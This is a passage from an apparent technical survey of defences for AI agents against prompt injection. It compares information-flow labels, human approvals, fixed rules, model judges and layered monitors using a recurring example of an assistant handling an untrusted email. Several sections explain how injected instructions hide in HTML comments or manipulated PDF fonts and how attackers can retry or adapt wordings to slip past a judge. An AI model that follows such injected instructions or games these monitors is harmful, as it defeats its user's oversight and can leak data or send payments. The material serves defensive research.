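| o3-mini | 18.8 / 16.4 | 50.1% / 59.1% | 64.3% / 69.8% |
| o4-mini | 36.8 / 19.2 | 53.2% / 59.4% | 75.7% / 73.2% |
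| GPT-5 | 41.3 / 7.3 | 57.1% / 72.7% | 78.9% / 80.0% |

With GPT-5, the rate of human interventions fell from about one for every two completed tasks to one for every eleven, but it tripled with GPT-4o, the oldest of the four models. PRUDENTIA relies on the planner to predict its own later steps, which a weaker model may do badly. In the only available cost comparison, which used GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA cost about twice as much to run as FIDES.

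HITL load leaves out some of the work a user would face because it excludes failed tasks, on the reasoning that a person would soon stop an agent that was making no progress. In most failed runs, the agent kept attempting actions that broke the policy, so a real user would have had to answer at least a few more prompts.

The measure also counts every intervention equally. Approving one payment means checking an amount and an account, while endorsing an email means judging everything in it. Suppose the email with ten tasks also contains a hidden instruction to pay a stranger. If Dana approves actions one by one, the payment appears in its own prompt, where she can refuse it. If she endorses the email, she can stop the payment only by finding the instruction in the text. Endorsement is safer only if she is more likely to notice the instruction than the payment.

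### Why PRUDENTIA does not declassify

Kolluri and colleagues offer no such choice for declassification, because they think approving one action takes better account of the situation than a blanket release. If Dana made the publication date public, the agent could then send it to anyone, including a rival publisher. When she approves a single message instead, she can see its recipient and text.

The argument is sound, but part of it applies to endorsement as well. Dana may trust an email enough to move a lunch appointment but not enough to change a bank account. Once she endorses the email, it is trusted for both. The reader labels in FIDES also allow a narrower form of declassification, since Dana could add only Rudi to the people permitted to read the date.

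### Finding an instruction in a whole document

PRUDENTIA's security results assume a reliable user. In measuring the approval load, Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would approve every request in a harmless run and stop any consequential action that resulted from an injection. An attacker cannot suppress an approval prompt, because fixed policy checks trigger it, but may influence what it displays. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge the danger of fatigue and leave prompt design to later work.

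There is little direct evidence on whether people notice injected instructions, and it is discouraging. In *You Told Me to Do It* (2026), 15 people from a European university each reviewed three README files, the documents that introduce a software project. None identified the injected instructions as suspicious in any of the 45 reviews. But the researchers asked them to make the text clearer and did not mention security. A user deciding whether to trust a document might read it more suspiciously. With only 15 readers, the result is also compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 18 per cent per reader.

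Warnings help somewhat, but people in one study still missed most attacks. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had compromised, on tasks such as choosing the best candidate from a set of CVs. They were asked afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual. With a single notice at the start, people noticed something in 8.6 per cent of cases. A reminder beside every answer raised this to 20 per cent, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25 per cent. Technical professionals did slightly worse than the others under all three warnings. The participants were judging an agent's output, though, not deciding whether to endorse a document.

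A person reading a web page often cannot see instructions that have been injected into it, even though a model can read them. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and other sources and confirmed about 15,300 injected instructions. About 70 per cent were in parts of a page that a browser does not display, such as HTML comments and metadata. Many of the instructions came from site owners trying to repel or detect bots, so the figure does not show how malicious attackers behave.

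PDF files have the same weakness. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) also describes manipulated fonts, which make the letters on the screen differ from the characters that software extracts. Dana could then read every visible word of a document, endorse it and still admit an instruction that never appeared on her screen.

Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, has offered ordinary users a form of endorsement. According to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*, the user decides separately whether the agent may contact a site and whether the fetched content may enter the model's context. Sites on the user's list of trusted domains skip the first check but not the second. The component that works this way is due for removal in February 2027. With its replacement, the user approves only contact with the site and gets no separate chance to review the content before the model reads it.

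A system could make endorsement easier by giving the user less text to approve. For the email with ten tasks, a quarantined model could extract the tasks as a short list, and ordinary code could display that list to Dana in plain characters. If she agreed, the system would endorse the list exactly as displayed and keep the email untrusted. A hidden instruction could then reach the planner only as a visible item on the list, and Dana would be much more likely to spot an eleventh task there.

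## Fixed rules as the gate

A fixed rule applies the same tests to every request, no matter how persuasively an email is worded. But it can apply only tests that somebody has already written as comparisons, so the hard part becomes choosing what to compare.

### What code can decide

Code can check where a value came from, who may read it, whether it matches another value and whether an event has already happened, all without interpreting any text.

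*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) gives an example of a rule about origin. An agent had to compile bibliographies in which every entry came from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. It acted by writing programs in Haskell, a language that rejects a program before it runs if it breaks the declared types. The function that writes to the bibliography file accepts only values of type Trusted, and only the function that fetches a DBLP record can create one. An ordinary agent with web search got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations, while the agent under the rule made no such errors in 925. The rule does not test relevance, so a file of genuine but useless entries would also pass.

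*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) adds rules about history, which allow an action only if another has already succeeded. Under such a rule, Dana's assistant could give out the publication date only after it had booked the printer. The paper also shows that a rule must test the label a call would produce, not just the label before it. One of the paper's test tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. The context is still clean before that call, so a rule that checked only the existing label would allow the tool to send the ledger.

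### Two policies for tool calls

Costa and colleagues propose two basic policies, which Kolluri and colleagues call trusted action and permitted flow:

- **Trusted action:** a consequential call may run only if the decision to make it arose in a trusted context. In the strict form, its arguments must be trusted too.
- **Permitted flow:** a call that sends data may run only if every recipient may already read that data.

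Let ℓ_f be the label of the decision to call tool f, and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ the labels of its arguments. The strict form of trusted action requires the integrity half of ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ to be T. Permitted flow requires R ⊆ S, where R is the set of recipients and S is the set of people who may read the data.

The table applies both policies to Dana's assistant, testing only the decision for trusted action.

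| What the assistant does | Trusted action | Permitted flow |
|---|---|---|
| A single model reads Rudi's email and the planning file, then sends him the date | Fails | Fails |
| A planner that has read neither sends Rudi the hidden draft, VAR3 | Passes | Fails |
| A single model reads only Rudi's email, then thanks him for it | Fails | Passes |
| A planner that has read neither sends Rudi a fixed acknowledgement | Passes | Passes |

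A system that requires both policies allows only the acknowledgement. Kolluri and colleagues require trusted action for most consequential tools, but they let a tool that sends data run if it satisfies either policy. This is a form of robust declassification. It allows the tool to send the hidden draft, on the assumption that a disclosure decided in a trusted context is intentional.

The thank-you message also goes out, even if an injected instruction caused it. Permitted flow limits what an injection can disclose but does not stop it from influencing the agent. Rudi could make the assistant promise him a free copy on Dana's behalf, because the promise reveals nothing he isn't allowed to read.

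In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues applied the looser form of trusted action, which ignores the labels of the arguments, even to payments. A planner could therefore send money to an account number from an untrusted bill without seeing the number. Dana's missing address exposed the same gap earlier. Requiring a trusted account number would close the gap, but it would also block payment of an honest bill if the number appeared nowhere else.

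### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues measured how many harmless AgentDojo tasks an agent could still complete under these rules. The table shows the percentages for OpenAI's o1 model. The last column shows the percentage of tasks that are data-independent, which FIDES should be able to complete without breaking a rule.

| Suite | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules | Data-independent tasks |
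|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 70.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 | 95.0 |
| Travel | 82.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 | 90.0 |
| Banking | 96.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 87.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 | 57.1 |

Hiding untrusted text from the planner recovers much of the loss in three of the suites. In banking and Slack, FIDES completes almost exactly the share of tasks that are data-independent, which suggests that the rules limit it there more than the model does. Many of the failed banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent.

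The match is partly luck, because models sometimes complete a task by guessing when the rules should stop them. In one such task, the agent must change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o changed the password after seeing a large payment, without opening its untrusted description.

Kolluri and colleagues also tested an ordinary agent with GPT-5. Under the label rules and without human approvals, it completed 43.4 per cent of tasks, well below both FIDES and PRUDENTIA. With no label rules and a person approving every consequential action, it completed 72.3 per cent, about as many as PRUDENTIA completed without approvals. A capable planner that knows the rules can therefore avoid most of the average drop in task completion that they cause.

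CaMeL has caused a much larger drop in completed tasks. Zhou and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with newer models, alongside their own system, ELBA. CaMeL writes its whole program before reading any data, while ELBA can write further programs as data arrives and reduces an agent's privileges to those of the sources the agent has read. The table gives the number of tasks completed.

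| Model | CaMeL, rules off | CaMeL, rules on | ELBA, rules off | ELBA, rules on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT 5.4 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

With its rules off, CaMeL does nearly as well as ELBA, so most of its shortfall comes from the rules. Small differences mean little with only 21 tasks, but ELBA also did better with the rules on in 105 runs with planted attacks. With Opus 4.7, it completed 52 tasks in those runs, and CaMeL completed 24.

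*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, while none of 629 attacks succeeded. Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, had measured a loss of 21.6 percentage points from CaMeL, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the setup.

All four models resisted every attack in Zhou and colleagues' standard test even with the rules off, so the test could not show what the rules add. The researchers therefore simulated a subagent already under an attacker's control by replacing its instructions with the injected text. In 735 runs per model, 16–42 per cent of these attacks succeeded without the rules, and none did with them. That count excludes 29 runs that AgentDojo scored as successful attacks but in which the researchers found no security violation on manual review. The rules also reduced the share of tasks completed from 67–76 per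 cent to 40–48 per cent, which is a large loss, but the protection no longer depends on the model resisting the injection.

### Releases issued by code

Rules can recover some of the lost work by releasing one value instead of trusting a whole document. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes such a system, CXI. Suppose a coding agent reads the log of a failed software build. The log names the file that caused the failure, but an attacker may have written part of the log.

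1. A model reads the log and proposes a file path, which remains untrusted.
2. Trusted code puts the path into a standard form and checks it against a trusted record of the project.
3. If the path passes, the code issues a release for that value, valid only for the file-path field of the proposed action.
4. A gate checks every field that could change the action's effect. Each needs either a trusted source or a release for that particular field.
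5. The gate uses up a single-use permission for this exact action, and the action runs.

The log may also contain the word "approved", but releasing the path does not let that word affect the approval field. The agent can quote the log in a comment as plain data. If another agent later reads the comment and can act on it, the text counts as untrusted again.

Santos-Grueiro calls the code in step 2 a declassifier, although the term for raising trust in a value is endorsement. The same method would work for secrecy. A model could propose a date for Dana's reply, and code could check it against the date field in the planning file and release it for that one message to Rudi. The release would not cover the printing costs or a message to a rival publisher.

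The protection depends on how closely the code can check the value. A path may exist and still be the wrong one, so whoever writes the log can steer the agent towards any file that passes the check. Santos-Grueiro's guarantee for CXI does not cover whether these checks are complete.

Some values, such as software patches and database commands, can do almost anything, so a simple check is not enough and CXI requires authorisation for their exact effect. In 400 coding episodes, CXI's agents completed 231 tasks safely, and Santos-Grueiro observed no action that bypassed the gate.

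### A model that can refuse but not allow

In CXI, the model supplies a candidate and code decides. A model can also review an action that code is ready to allow. *Agent libOS* shows how to do this without relying on the model for safety, because its runtime requires every check to pass. Among other things, an operation must have the right permission and enough budget, stay within the current task's limits, and be approved by a fixed policy or a person. Sending sensitive data also requires a recipient cleared for it or an exact, single-use release. Neither makes untrusted data trusted, which is a separate requirement.

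A classifier in this system may veto a release or refer it to someone else, but cannot allow it. Let A be the set of actions that all the other checks allow, and J the set that the model judge would approve. If the judge can only veto actions, the system runs only those in A ∩ J. That set lies inside A whatever J contains, so the system can guarantee that nothing outside A runs, even if an attacker fully controls the judge. The judge is therefore outside the trusted computing base for that guarantee. If the judge could also allow actions by itself, the system would run everything in A ∪ J, and one bad approval could break the guarantee.

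The judge can still make the agent useless, because A ∩ J may be empty. Rudi could fill an honest question with phrases that look like an attack, and the judge would then block every reply to him. Referring doubtful cases to Dana avoids some needless refusals, but then safety depends on how carefully she reads them.

*Agent libOS* also supports configured rules for semantic auto-approval. If a model supplies such an approval, it helps to allow the operation, so its mistakes matter for safety again.

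APPA lets a rule, a person or a model judge authorise a call that the labels would block, but only within a mandate declared in advance. Dana's developer could let a judge approve only messages to Rudi that contain nothing but catalogue information. Code can enforce the limit on recipients, but it can enforce the limit on content only if the catalogue information carries its own label. An attacker who fools the judge gains at most what the mandate permits. Each approval covers one exact call and changes no label, so the next message needs a new approval.

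The judge is now part of the trusted computing base, but the mandate limits the damage it can do. Unlike a veto, this arrangement can reduce label creep. APPA completed between 64.2 and 91 per cent of tasks in its authors' tests, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected episodes.

### Who writes the rules

Somebody has to label every source of data and assign a policy to every tool. For the AgentDojo benchmark, Costa and colleagues did this by hand for 27 tools. They marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it, so their labels covered every place where an attack would appear. The absence of successful attacks shows that the rules work when the labels are right, but not that a developer without a list of the attacks would get the labels right.

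Reader labels also involve guesswork. Costa and colleagues assumed that an email's permitted readers were its sender and recipients, although the email may since have gone to others. They suggest that a system might also mark a document as trusted after a prompt-injection classifier has cleared it, in which case the fixed rule would depend on a model's output. They warn that this could weaken the guarantee.

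Labelling is hardest on a computer screen, where a site's own buttons appear next to text from strangers. In SA-CUA, Seip and colleagues have a model write the labelling rules without seeing that text. The model receives the page's accessibility tree, a structured description of the screen made for tools such as screen readers, after code has replaced each piece of text with its length. The tree still includes information such as whether an element is a button or a heading.

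The model uses this outline to propose rules for which parts the site's operator controls. It then deletes rules that cover too much or nothing. A last check applies the remaining rules to the real text and can remove a rule but not add one. An attacker's text might therefore cause SA-CUA to hide more of the screen, but it cannot make this check reveal anything. SA-CUA stores the rules and reuses them on pages with the same address pattern, such as other posts in a forum.

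Everything on the page starts hidden, and the rules reveal what is trusted. The rival method, untrusted content masking (UCM), starts with everything visible and uses rules to hide what is untrusted. Seip and colleagues tested both on screen captures they labelled by hand. The full set had 160 captures from 18 websites and 13 desktop applications, but UCM works only on web pages, so the table covers the 115 web captures.

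| Model that wrote the rules | Method | Untrusted free text left visible | Trusted content hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | SA-CUA | 0% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | UCM | 44.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | SA-CUA | 0% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | UCM | 36.7% | 4.7% |

On all 160 captures, SA-CUA still left no untrusted free text visible, and it hid 76.8 and 61.8 per cent of the trusted content. The comparison is somewhat unfair to UCM, which is designed for site owners to supply the labels. But it shows why the default matters, because a missing rule makes SA-CUA hide useful content such as a button, while it makes UCM show the planner text written by a stranger.

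The count of zero leaks covers about 6,500 pieces of untrusted free text, but many came from the same sites. If each of the 31 websites and applications counts as one case, the result is compatible with leaks on up to about 9 per cent of similar ones. The count also excludes short values such as prices and dates. SA-CUA has an optional shortcut that reveals these values because they cannot hold an instruction, although a false price could still mislead the planner. With the shortcut on, about 60 per cent of the untrusted short values were visible.

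Having a model write rules in advance is safer than having it judge each action, because the attacker's text isn't in its input when it writes the rules, and a developer can test them before any agent relies on them. However, the rules also remove more than half of the legitimate screen content.

### True, private and possibly suitable

Suppose Rudi asks why the catalogue is late, and the planning file says the designer is in hospital. The information is true and comes from a trusted source. The permitted-flow policy blocks the answer because Rudi isn't allowed to read the file. The trusted-action policy allows it if the planner had read nothing untrusted when it decided to reply. Neither policy depends on whether Dana would want Rudi to know.

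Whether a disclosure is suitable depends on its purpose and wording as well as its recipient, so a more precise reader list would not be enough. Dana's colleagues may all know about the designer's illness, and so be permitted readers, but she might not want it mentioned in a message about printing schedules. SA-CUA does not address this problem because it protects integrity but not confidentiality. Its agent could still put a private fact in a public post.

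A developer could write an acceptable answer in advance, as in Minimum-Necessary Communication, perhaps "production has been delayed". That works for questions the developer foresaw. If Rudi then asks whether the designer is all right, he may be a stranger looking for gossip or an old friend of hers, and his email would have the same labels either way.

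## Errors, volume and cost when gates are combined

Labels alone can't determine whether Rudi should hear about the designer's health, so a system with fixed rules has to refer that question to a model or to Dana. Working systems therefore combine several gates. Their performance depends on the number of requests, the share that are dangerous, and whether the gates make the same mistakes.

### A small error rate at high volume

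Suppose, as an illustration, that an agent proposes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. A judge has the error rates that Anthropic published for auto mode in March 2026, 0.4 per cent false alarms and 17 per cent misses. On average, it would produce these results:

| Actions | Judge blocks | Judge allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dangerous | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| 9,990 harmless | 40 | 9,950 |

Only about one block in six is correct, because harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to one. If only one action in 10,000 were dangerous, about one block in 50 would be correct.

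The confidence interval for that miss rate is roughly 9 to 30 per cent, which means between one and three misses here. The share of dangerous actions is invented, and it affects the number of misses even more. With 100 dangerous actions, about 17 would get through.

Reviewing the 48 blocks is still a much better use of Dana's time than answering 10,000 prompts. At the median speeds that Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues measured, answering 10,000 of their plainest prompts would take about 45 hours, while answering 48 prompts that explain an action's combined effect would take about 27 minutes. But Dana would never see the two dangerous actions that the judge allowed.

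### What a second gate adds

The usual argument for a second gate is multiplication. If each of two gates misses 10 per cent of dangerous actions, both should miss only 1 per cent. This is true only if their errors are independent. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives the general formula. For miss rates p₁ and p₂, and a correlation ρ between the two gates' misses, the share that both miss is

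p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two gates can have correlated errors without sharing any flaw. Suppose half of the dangerous actions are obvious and neither gate misses them, while each gate misses a random 20 per cent of the other half. Each gate then misses 10 per cent overall. Both gates miss the same 2 per cent, twice the 1 per cent expected if their errors were independent, even though the correlation between their errors is only 0.11.

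The counts from Anthropic's study of paid testers make it possible to check this for a person and a model:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 13.6 per cent of the commands overall, but only 5 per cent of the 116 that the classifier allowed. If the errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of those instead of six. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would have stopped 89.6 per cent of the commands, compared with 89.0 per cent for the classifier alone. Even independent errors would have raised this to only 90.5 per cent, so the main problem was how little the testers caught.

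### Errors that models share

Using models from different companies does not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

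One can express the loss as a number of effective votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, this is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on how one sentence relates to another, for example whether the two contradict each other. The correlation between judges was φ = 0.391, so their nine votes carried about as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 / 0.391 = 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time and the best single judge 71.8 per cent. The answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen, and people often disagreed, so some of the shared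 errors may be defensible readings.

Newer models also make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. A panel of six frontier models and five weaker open ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes. But this greater independence is not a sufficient reason to add weak judges, because the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the majority of the three frontier models.

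A gate does not have to follow the majority of its judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions and the best model on 90.5 per cent, but for 98.4 per cent of them, at least one model was right. A gate that blocks whenever any judge objects would catch a problem that only one judge notices, but it would also block whenever any judge raises a false alarm.

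*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measures this effect in two monitors, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which each had a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. When either could block a request, the combined rate rose to 1.8 per cent and the pair missed 108 of 344 test requests. After the researchers made both monitors less sensitive to bring the combined rate back to at most 1 per cent, the pair missed 163. It would have missed 149 if the monitors' errors had been independent. Another pair missed 190, almost exactly the 192 expected from independent errors, so some monitors fail nearly independently.

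### Rules and judges together

Rules and models probably find different cases difficult, which should make them a better combination than two models. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this on 1,119 agent actions, 560 of which a gate should have blocked. The gates were a set of 174 text-matching rules and four model judges. Two of the combinations show the difference:

| Combination | Missed by each alone | Missed by both | Expected if independent |
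|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5%, 10.5% | 5.2% | 1.1% |
| Rules and Claude Opus | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

Yang converts each result into the number of independent gates that would produce it, n = ln P / ln g, where P is the share that every gate missed and g is the geometric mean of the gates' own miss rates. The two Claude judges were equivalent to 1.3 independent gates, and the rules with Claude Opus to 2.1. Across all pairs, the range was 1.2–1.6 for two judges and 1.8–2.1 for the rules with one judge. The rules' misses did not correlate significantly with any judge's, but the tests were too small to establish independence.

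Combining gates with independent errors helps little if one gate misses most of the dangerous actions. The rules missed about 6 per cent on the two sets of actions that their developers had used to tune or correct them, but 53 per cent on the third set, which covered cloud services and similar systems. Adding rules for cloud services lowered their overall miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent, but any panel of three judges already blocked every additional action that these rules stopped. The combined system was therefore no safer, although a test of the rules alone would have shown an improvement.

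The results also depend on how one counts referrals. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person. Its miss rate is 1.4 per cent if every referral counts as a catch and 9.8 per cent if none does. For example, a reviewer who refused 13.6 per cent of these referrals, the rate among Anthropic's testers, would stop about six of the 47, leaving a miss rate of 8.7 per cent.

### Hand-offs and retries

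Errors also build up when agents pass work to each other. Suppose each hand-off has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly marking an untrusted claim as trusted. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 20 hand-offs is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18.2 per cent.

Correlated errors make this figure smaller, because they tend to fall in the same runs, but it must lie between 1 and 20 per cent whatever the correlation. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example with two steps that each fail 5 per cent of the time. The correlation lowers the chance that at least one fails from 9.75 to 8.33 per cent, which helps a chain in which every step must work. It also raises the chance that both fail from 0.25 to 1.67 per cent, which makes a pair of gates less reliable when one is the backup for the other.

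An error rate of 1 per cent may be optimistic. In Hu's tests, at least 10 per cent of summaries presented an unverified authorization as fact. At that rate, a chain of three summaries would in 27 per cent of cases lose the warning that the authorization is unverified, because later summaries cannot restore it.

These calculations describe accidents, but an attacker can try again after a refusal, and the chance of success grows with each attempt, as it did for FlowSeal's blocked agents. Against a judge that misses 1 per cent of attacks, 100 independent attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. At the 5.7 per cent miss rate of auto mode's classifier on synthetic data leaks, 20 independent attempts would give a 69 per cent chance. Verdicts on near-identical attempts are usually correlated, so an attacker who only repeated the same attempt would have a lower chance of success.

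An attacker can learn from each refusal and choose what to try next. An average miss rate describes the cases in a test set, and an attacker has no reason to send typical ones. If he finds a wording that a judge reliably approves, the judge will miss nearly all the attempts that use it, even if it still scores 99 per cent on the test. Auto mode's limit on blocks restricts the attempts in one session but not the number of sessions. Yang's tests didn't include an attacker who adapted to the gates, so the good result for combining rules with a judge doesn't apply to such an attacker.

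### Mistakes that can't be undone

If the system lowers the secrecy label on the printing costs by mistake, it can reverse the change only until someone, such as Rudi, reads them. If it wrongly endorses Rudi's email as trusted and Dana notices before the assistant acts on it, the system can restore the untrusted label to the email and everything derived from it. Restoring the label no longer helps after the assistant has paid an invoice or sent a reply because of the email. A short delay before sending therefore gives Dana a chance to correct either mistake.

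A gate should therefore be stricter where mistakes are permanent. Let h be the harm from wrongly allowing an action, c the cost of wrongly blocking it, and p the chance that it is bad. Blocking is better when p × h exceeds (1 − p) × c, or

p > c / (c + h).

Suppose, with invented amounts, that a needless block costs Dana 1 pound of her time. If a leak would cost her 1,000 pounds, she should block any message with more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking. If a mistaken edit would cost her 20 pounds to repair, she should block any edit with more than about a 5 per cent chance of being mistaken.

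Auto mode's classifier, for example, has two stages, the first more cautious than the second. If ten of 10,000 actions are dangerous, using the first stage alone would prevent about one more miss than using both, but it would raise about 810 more false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a miss does at least about 780 times as much harm as a false alarm. A leaked medical file may well do that much harm, but an edit that version control can undo does not. A designer could therefore use the first stage alone for releases and both stages for changes that are easy to reverse.

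### Old diplomatic cables

The US State Department has used machine learning for declassification in the government's sense of deciding which secret records the public may read. An executive order automatically declassifies records of permanent historical value after 25 years, unless a review finds a reason to exempt them. The department had to review about 100,000 diplomatic cables a year, and expected to review far more records as email replaced cables.

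Its model is a classifier rather than a language model that writes text. It learned from reviewers' decisions on older cables, and the American Historical Association notes that it does not understand the information it sorts. It gives each cable a score from 0 to 1. A low score means release, a high score means keep classified, and people decide the cables in between. The State Department's *Piloting Machine Learning for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Requests* (2023) gives the results for 78,023 cables from 1997 that people had already reviewed:

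| Model's decision | Cables | Conflicts with the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 48,707 | 346 |
| Keep classified | 883 | 164 |
| Undecided | 28,433 | – |

The model agreed with the reviewers on 98.97 per cent of the cables it decided. Nearly all cables can be released, so this is only slightly more than the 97.9 per cent agreement that would have come from releasing every cable it decided. Reviewers had exempted about 2,700 of the 78,023 cables from release, and the model marked 346 of those 2,700, about 13 per cent, for release.

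Some of those conflicts were probably the reviewers' mistakes. In the Office of Government Information Services' official minutes, *September 7* (2023), a State Department manager reported that reviewers who rechecked conflicting decisions often decided the model was right, and that two reviewers sometimes disagreed with each other. A committee member pointed out that, at a large enough scale, a 2 per cent error rate could affect tens of thousands of records.

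The department then used the model on cables from 1998, which nobody had reviewed. *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024) reports that reviewers agreed with 99.9 per cent of the sampled releases in a first round of checks and 99.5 per cent in a second, after retraining. They agreed with only 86.9 and 58.1 per cent, respectively, of the decisions to keep a cable classified. The department attributes the 58.1 per cent figure to reviewers misreading the guidance, and says that reminding them of the policy solved the problem. If so, human checks can themselves be wrong on a large scale.

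People decided 20 per cent of the cables, and the department accepted the model's decisions on the rest. The department reports saving over 80 per cent of the time reviewers would have spent reading every cable. A manual review took a year, while the whole cycle with the model took 20 weeks, including people's work. The model assigned its decisions in 20 to 30 minutes. If 0.5 per cent of the roughly 97,000 accepted decisions were wrong, about 490 cables would be affected.

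People still check every decision to keep a cable classified, every undecided cable and a random sample of the releases. They also label new training data and watch for changes in the topics that cables cover, and the department added another check before publication. Most human effort goes into decisions that the department could reverse later. People check only a sample of the releases, which the department cannot take back, because releases make up about 98 per cent of the total. The department partly compensates by requiring much more confidence for a release. In the 1997 test, the model had to give a cable a score below 0.01 to release it, but only above 0.90 to keep it classified.

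By June 2024 the model had reviewed 450,000 cables, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). The department's *Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2025) adds that the model assisted with the 1999 cables in 2024, and that the department was still exploring its use on other records. The programme is good evidence that a model can do most of a large, uniform review. It is much weaker evidence about agents, because the people who wrote cables in 1998 weren't trying to fool a classifier, and most secrets lose importance in 25 years.

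### An order for the gates

These results favour putting the gates that an attacker can influence least at the front, and saving people for what is left.

| Gate | What it settles | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Actions that a source, recipient or earlier event decides, and bans without exceptions | Actions that are blocked only by a tainted label, with a record of where the taint came from |
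| Evidence checks | Values that an independent source confirms | Values that nothing confirms, with the sources consulted |
| Model judge | Questions of meaning, within limits that the rules enforce | Doubtful cases, and permanent actions outside those limits |
| Person | Consent, exceptions and facts that only the person can find out | Nothing; without an answer, the action stays blocked |

Rules go first because they take almost no resources to run and persuasive wording can't change their results. Evidence checks come before the model because they give it facts it would otherwise lack, such as whether an account number appears in Dana's contact book. Looking up evidence can take more resources than running the model, so a designer may want a lightweight model to screen actions earlier, which is safe as long as that model can only refuse them.

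A similar order in OpenAI's illustrative sample for Codex left the user only three of 10,000 actions to decide. The drawback is that an approval at any step ends the review. In the example with ten dangerous actions, Dana sees only what the judge blocks, so she can't catch the two it wrongly allowed. Checking a random 2.5 per cent of the approvals, the share that the State Department first sampled, would add about 250 reviews and give only a 5 per cent chance of finding either mistake. A sample that small can reveal that a judge has become much worse, but it rarely catches a particular mistake. For permanent actions with serious consequences, the judge should therefore be able to refuse but not approve, so that a person still reviews every action it does not refuse.

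The payment to the author's new bank account, which neither the contact book nor a judge could settle, would go through all four gates and end with Dana. The prompt should show her both account numbers and their sources. It should omit any opinion from the judge that the email looks genuine, since Dana can see everything that opinion is based on.
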